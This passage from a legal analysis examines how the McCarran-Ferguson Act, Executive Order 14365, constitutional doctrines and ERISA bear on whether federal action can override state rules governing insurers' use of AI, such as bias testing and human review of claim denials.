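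The Supreme Court unanimously let the suit go ahead. To "invalidate" a law ordinarily means to make it ineffective without replacing it, and to "supersede" it means to replace it with another rule. RICO did neither to Nevada's insurance law, so the case depended on whether RICO would "impair" that law.

In *Humana v. Forsyth*, Humana argued that "impair" kept federal law out of insurance unless Congress expressly provided otherwise. The Justice Department's brief took nearly the opposite view, treating "invalidate", "impair" and "supersede" as synonyms for "preempt". The Supreme Court took a position between the two and cited the NAIC's brief for it. It held that a general federal law applies to insurers if it does not directly conflict with state regulation, frustrate a declared state policy or interfere with the state's administrative regime.

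RICO passed that test because Nevada already prohibited the alleged fraud and let victims sue. Its courts could also award punitive damages, which might exceed RICO's triple damages because the state's cap did not protect insurers that acted in bad faith. The Court also noted that Nevada had filed no brief objecting to the suit, so a commissioner who believes a federal AI law disrupts state regulation would be wise to tell the court.

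### Four possible federal AI laws

The easiest hypothetical is a federal ban on enforcing state AI rules. The ban would "invalidate" the bias-testing rule because it would make the rule ineffective without replacing it. Section 2(b) would therefore preserve the state rule unless the ban specifically related to insurance.

If Congress replaced state testing rules with a national standard, it would "supersede" them, and the result would be the same. But Congress could instead set a minimum standard and allow stricter state rules. That would not displace the state rules, so insurers would have to meet both the state and federal standards.

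If Congress required every company that uses high-risk AI to pay for an independent audit each year, an insurer could commission the audit and still run the state's bias test. Doing both would cost more, but extra cost is not enough to impair a state law. The Court made a similar point about taxes, which insurers pay to both federal and state governments. The audit requirement would therefore apply alongside the state's test, unless it obstructed state regulation in some other way, for example by forbidding insurers to show audited models to state examiners.

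A safe harbor is harder to classify. Suppose federal law shields a company from liability for discrimination by its model if the model passes a federal bias test. State law is unaffected if the shield covers only federal claims. But if it also covers state penalties, the commissioner could not fine an insurer whose model passed the federal test and failed the state's. That would interfere with the state's administrative regime, so section 2(b) should preserve the penalty.

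If Congress wrote a safe harbor just for insurers' models, however, the federal protection would prevail over conflicting state rules because the statute would specifically relate to insurance.

### The fair-housing cases

The Fair Housing Act, a 1968 civil rights law, is the closest existing parallel to a federal AI duty on insurers. In 2013 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a rule under the Act on disparate impact, which means liability for a practice with discriminatory effects, even unintended ones. The rule didn't exempt home insurance. A home insurer's pricing model could charge Black homeowners more without using race, so the dispute over applying the rule to insurers is similar to the one over bias testing.

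Two trade associations sued HUD over its disparate-impact rule. In Illinois, the Property Casualty Insurers Association of America argued that the McCarran-Ferguson Act required HUD to include exclusions or safe harbors for home insurers (U.S. District Court, 2014). The court held that HUD could leave the question to judges in individual cases, but that HUD had not adequately considered reverse preemption (Simpson Thacher, *Illinois Court Rules That Insurers May Be Held Liable*, 2024). HUD reinstated the rule in 2023, and the court upheld HUD's decision in March 2024 (Bloomberg Law, *HUD Disparate-Impact Rule for Homeowners Insurance Held Valid*, 2024).

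In federal court in Washington, the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies argued that state law already dictates how insurers may classify risks and therefore leaves no room for disparate-impact claims about underwriting or rates. The association also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court rules in favor of HUD in disparate impact rule case* (2023). The U.S. District Court ruled for HUD.

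Deciding reverse preemption case by case fits *Humana*, because the answer depends on each state's law. If a state also prohibits the discriminatory practice, a federal claim mostly adds a remedy. The Supreme Court cited a 1992 fair-housing case against a Wisconsin insurer in which an appeals court reasoned this way. But if a state statute expressly allows home insurers to price by credit score, and a plaintiff claims that the scores have an unlawful racial effect, the insurer could argue that the federal claim would frustrate a declared state policy.

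Both associations appealed. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, was considering the preemption issue in January 2025, according to Law360's *Property Casualty Insurers Association of America v. Adrianne Todman, et al* (2024). In the Washington case, HUD told the appeals court that it intended to reconsider the 2023 rule. It sent a draft replacement to the White House budget office in August 2025, and the draft was still under review in October, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Trump Administration Likely to Shield Property Insurers From 'Disparate Impact' Liability*. Even if HUD withdraws the rule, the Fair Housing Act will still allow private lawsuits, in which insurers can raise the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

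## Can state rules be overridden without a new federal AI statute?

Congress has not banned state AI rules, so the insurer in the pricing case would need another way to defeat the bias-testing rule. The obvious candidate is President Trump's executive order on state AI laws.

### What Executive Order 14365 directs

Trump signed the order on December 11, 2025, and the Federal Register published it five days later as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. According to the law firm briefing Sullivan & Cromwell's *Dec. 2025 Executive Order on AI and Implications for State Insurance Regulation* (2026), the order gave the attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state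 laws. It also told the department to deny some broadband money to states with such laws, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state law.

The order also called for a draft bill to preempt state AI laws. Foley & Lardner points out that the order's list of subjects to leave to the states includes child safety and state governments' own use of AI, but not insurance.

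None of this displaces a state law. A president can direct federal officials, but preemption needs a source such as the Constitution, a treaty or an Act of Congress. An agency rule can preempt state law only if Congress gave the agency that power. Sullivan & Cromwell call the order "precatory", meaning that it expresses a wish. That fairly describes its effect on states, though federal agencies still have to carry it out.

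State insurance officials objected anyway. The NAIC said on December 16 that the order could affect routine analytical tools "even when no true AI is involved", and it asked the administration to at least affirm state regulation of AI in insurance. NCOIL, the legislators' group, was "greatly disturbed" (Hilton, 2025, *Legislators 'greatly disturbed' by Trump order hijacking oversight of AI*), and in its April 2026 resolution it called the order "constitutionally questionable".

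Birrane, the Model Bulletin's main author, expected the effect on insurance to be minimal because the McCarran-Ferguson Act would protect state rules from the task force. Sullivan & Cromwell agree with her about preemption, interstate commerce, the FCC and the FTC. But they add a claim she does not discuss, which is that rules against biased AI violate the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The Justice Department has already made that claim in court, and the McCarran-Ferguson Act is no defense to it.

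### The FTC and the FCC

The FTC proposed its *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) in July 2026, almost four months late. It argued that a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers an AI system's output toward an ideological goal. The FTC cited Colorado's general AI law as an example of a state forcing companies to do this, and argued that federal regulation implicitly preempts such a law wherever the two conflict. The law firm Steptoe notes that the FTC framed the statement as guidance rather than a rule. In its comments, the digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that the FTC cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced.

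The FTC has a more basic problem with insurers, because under the special clause in section 2(b), the FTC Act applies to insurance only where state law does not regulate it. The Supreme Court read that clause in the states' favor in *FTC v. National Casualty Co.* (1958). The FTC had ordered two insurers to stop running misleading ads for health and accident policies. It argued that a state's general ban on deceptive insurance practices did not count as regulation until the state had developed and applied detailed standards. The Court held that the ban was enough.

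That decision helps states that rely on the Model Bulletin, because the bulletin is based on the same kind of general statute. A state probably does not need a detailed AI rule to block FTC regulation.

The clause has limits. In *FTC v. Travelers Health Association* (1960), a Nebraska insurer mailed advertisements across the country, and the Court held that Nebraska's law did not block the FTC from protecting people in other states. The FTC also has more room to act against a software company that misleads insurers about a pricing model it sells them, since that sale may not be the business of insurance. Health insurers lost most of their antitrust exemption in 2021, but the change extended the FTC Act to them only for unfair methods of competition. It does not help the FTC here because the agency's AI theory is about deception.

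The FCC is further behind because the order told it to begin a proceeding after Commerce had identified the onerous state laws, and Sullivan & Cromwell reported on July 16 that Commerce had not published its list. Any disclosure standard the FCC adopted would need authority from the Communications Act, which deals with communications by wire and radio. A rule has no more force than the statute that authorizes it, so section 2(b) should protect a conflicting state insurance law from an FCC rule as it would from the Communications Act itself.

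### Interstate commerce

The task force's instructions also mention state laws that unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, a court can strike down a state law whose burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. A national insurer could complain that it has to run a different bias test in every state.

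*Western & Southern Life Insurance Co. v. State Board of Equalization* (1981) largely rules out Commerce Clause challenges to state insurance laws. California charged an extra tax to insurers from states that taxed California's insurers more heavily. An Ohio life insurer challenged the tax and lost. The Supreme Court held that Congress had "removed all Commerce Clause limitations" on the states' power to regulate and tax the business of insurance when it passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act.

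The Constitution gives Congress the power over interstate commerce, so Congress can let the states use it. Congress did so in section 1 of the Act.

Two kinds of state AI rule might still be open to challenge. The first is a general AI law, which the Act does not protect just because some of the companies it covers are insurers. The second is a rule that dictates how an insurer prices policies sold in other states. In *Travelers Health*, the Supreme Court doubted that Congress had meant to let one state regulate insurance activity in another. A test limited to policies sold in the state avoids that problem.

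### Equal protection and the Colorado case

Congress can authorize state laws that the Commerce Clause would otherwise forbid, but it cannot exempt states from the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause. The Supreme Court applied that distinction to insurance in *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Ward* (1985). Alabama taxed its own insurers' premiums at 1 percent and those of out-of-state insurers at 3 or 4 percent. The Court held, by five votes to four, that favoring local companies in this way was not a legitimate purpose under the Equal Protection Clause. The McCarran-Ferguson Act protected the tax from a Commerce Clause challenge but not from an equal protection claim.

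Most business regulation passes an equal protection challenge easily, because a state usually needs only a rational reason for treating companies differently. Laws that classify people by race must meet a much stricter test, so the Justice Department argues that rules against algorithmic bias are racial classifications.

It made the argument in *x.AI v. Weiser*. Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, a general AI law passed in 2024, required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in areas including employment, housing and insurance. The AI company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, under the First Amendment and the Commerce, Due Process and Equal Protection Clauses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

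The United States joined the suit on April 24. It argued that companies could avoid unequal outcomes only by taking race, sex and religion into account when they built and used their models. It also objected to the law's exemption for discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The Justice Department had already been a party to the case for almost two months when Levy reported in June that the White House had given no indication of going to court against a state's AI law.

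The court allowed the government to intervene under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which lets it join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. The government can join only after someone else has sued, so to challenge an insurance rule this way, the task force would need an insurer or software vendor willing to sue.

No judge has ruled on the argument. Three days after the government joined xAI's case, the court approved an agreement to suspend enforcement of Colorado's law. The reason was that the state would probably replace the law, not that xAI was likely to win (Arnold & Porter, 2026).

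Colorado replaced its earlier AI law in May with Senate Bill 26-189, which drops the detailed impact assessments and instead requires companies to tell consumers when they use automated decision-making, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked*. The new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules before then, as the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* explains. The agreement not to enforce the earlier law also covers the new one. Once the rules are final, xAI has 28 days to ask for an injunction. The docket showed no ruling as of November 16, and the court may never rule on equal protection. In the National Law Review's view, the new law makes many of xAI's claims moot because it removes the duties xAI challenged.

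Neither the agreement nor the repeal affects Colorado's 2021 insurance law, which is a separate statute. But Sullivan & Cromwell warns that insurance rules that impose similar duties to prevent discriminatory effects could face the same challenge.

How vulnerable a state rule is to legal challenge would depend on what it requires an insurer to do after finding a disparity. Suppose a car insurer's model uses shopping history, and Black drivers pay $1,200 a year while white drivers who pose the same risk pay $1,000. A state could require the insurer to drop shopping history for every driver if it adds nothing to the prediction of accidents. Or the state could require the insurer to cut Black drivers' premiums until the two averages match, which would mean setting prices by race and would probably be unconstitutional.

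Colorado's 2021 law is closer to the first approach. It treats a disproportionately negative outcome as unfair discrimination only if it exceeds what losses and costs reasonably explain, so an insurer can keep a price difference that reflects risk.

The Justice Department could reply that even the first approach makes insurers monitor results by race and change their models because of what they find. It would have some support in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), where the Supreme Court held that a city violated federal employment law by throwing out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates did much better than Black candidates. But in *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court allowed lawsuits over discriminatory effects under the Fair Housing Act, while warning that remedies should be race-neutral where possible.

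A rule that requires testing and race-neutral fixes therefore looks defensible, though less secure than Birrane's account implies. The Model Bulletin is safer on this point because it only encourages bias testing.

The McCarran-Ferguson Act also doesn't protect state rules from First Amendment claims, which matters for rules that require insurers to tell customers about AI. In August 2026, the Justice Department backed xAI's free-speech challenge to a Minnesota ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, as Constantin (2026) reported in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. The judge refused an injunction in September, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and the company appealed, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

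### Broadband money

The federal government can also pay a state to give up a rule. The Senate tried this in 2025, when it changed the House's flat moratorium into a condition on broadband funding before dropping it.

Section 2(b) may not apply to such a funding condition. A state that turns down the money keeps its insurance law intact, so the condition has not impaired that law. A state that accepts the money stops enforcing its law because it agreed to. A state could argue that heavy financial pressure impairs its law in practice, but it would do better to rely on the constitutional limits on federal spending.

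Under *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), Congress must state a condition on federal funds clearly, and the condition must relate to the purpose of the money. States would argue that a bias test for car insurance is unrelated to money for laying cable. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Supreme Court added that a threat to existing funds can be large enough to be coercive.

Another weakness of the order's condition is that it comes from the president, while agencies can attach only conditions that Congress has authorized. The order itself applies "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". The condition covers the federal broadband money left after states have paid for new networks. About $20 billion was still on hold in June, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The agency in charge, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration,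 missed its March deadline for guidance and then promised it for the summer. According to Stateside's *Broadband Funding Advances, Digital Equity Returns*, it was still unclear how Commerce would enforce the AI condition.

A dispute in California suggests how conditions on federal grants might limit state rules without a new statute. The state had until November 1, 2026, to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant, on terms that would stop it from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years (Dayen, 2026, *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections*). California took the money but said it still wanted to enforce its rules on net neutrality and basic telephone service (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*). The NTIA did not give way (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*).

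Those terms are not about AI, but an insurance commissioner has reason to worry about the precedent. The governor or legislature might decide that broadband money is worth more than an insurance rule, and the commissioner might have little say. If the state promised not to enforce the rule and then enforced it, the federal government would usually withhold the money or demand it back. The insurer in the pricing case probably could not use the state's promise as a defense to a fine.

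### International agreements

The president has more power over state insurance law when it affects foreign affairs. California passed a law in 1999 that required insurers to disclose policies they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, so that Holocaust survivors and their heirs could find unpaid claims. The federal government had meanwhile negotiated an agreement with Germany to settle such claims through a voluntary fund.

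In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down, by five votes to four, a California law requiring insurers to disclose policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. The Court held that the law interfered with the president's policy of encouraging voluntary settlement of Holocaust-era insurance claims, even though the agreement with Germany that reflected this policy had no clause preempting state law. California also relied on the McCarran-Ferguson Act, but the Court said the Act addressed preemption by domestic commerce legislation, not by the president's conduct of foreign affairs.

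A president could try to invoke *Garamendi* by signing an AI agreement with another country and arguing that state rules obstruct it. That argument looks weak against a state rule requiring bias tests for car insurance. *Garamendi* relied on a long history of presidents settling claims against foreign countries and their citizens, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Court refused to extend that power to a presidential order directing state courts to comply with an international judgment. The executive order on AI is domestic policy, even though it mentions global dominance.

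The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets certain international insurance agreements override state insurance measures, but only where those measures treat foreign insurers worse than American ones. It expressly exempts state rules on rates, premiums, underwriting and sales practices, which cover most of what states want to regulate in insurers' AI.

### Health coverage

Health insurers can already challenge state rules under federal statutes. The most important is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), which governs benefit plans that private employers provide. ERISA preempts state laws that relate to those plans, but its saving clause exempts state laws that regulate insurance. Because ERISA explicitly addresses insurance, section 2(b) does not protect state laws from it, so states have to rely on the saving clause.

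When an employer buys coverage from an insurer, that clause probably saves California's Senate Bill 1120 from preemption. The bill reserves medical-necessity denials for health professionals. In *Rush Prudential HMO v. Moran* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois law that gave patients an independent doctor's review when their health plan refused treatment as unnecessary. Like Senate Bill 1120, the Illinois law regulated who decides whether treatment is medically necessary.

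But many employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. ERISA forbids states to treat these self-funded plans as insurers, and in *FMC Corp. v. Holliday* (1990) the Court held that state insurance laws therefore cannot regulate them. Most American workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans. If the same company reviewed two Californians' claims with the same AI tool, Senate Bill 1120 would protect only the one whose employer had bought insurance. Federal rules require self-funded plans to consult a health professional about denials based on medical judgment, but only on appeal.

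ERISA also limits the remedies a state can give patients. In *Aetna Health Inc. v. Davila* (2004), patients sued under a Texas law for injuries they blamed on their health plans' refusal to pay for care. The Court held that ERISA's remedies were exclusive. Those remedies generally cover the unpaid benefit but not the injury. California can fine an insurer that lets software deny care, but it probably cannot give a patient in an employer's plan the right to sue for damages over the denial.

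States have even less control over Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of Medicare's beneficiaries. Federal standards for these plans supersede all state laws except those on licensing and solvency, so California cannot apply Senate Bill 1120 to them. For now, the federal rules are similar to California's. A plan may use an algorithm to help decide whether care is necessary, but it must consider the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other suitable professional must review a denial before the plan issues it. If the federal government relaxed those rules, states could not replace them with their own.
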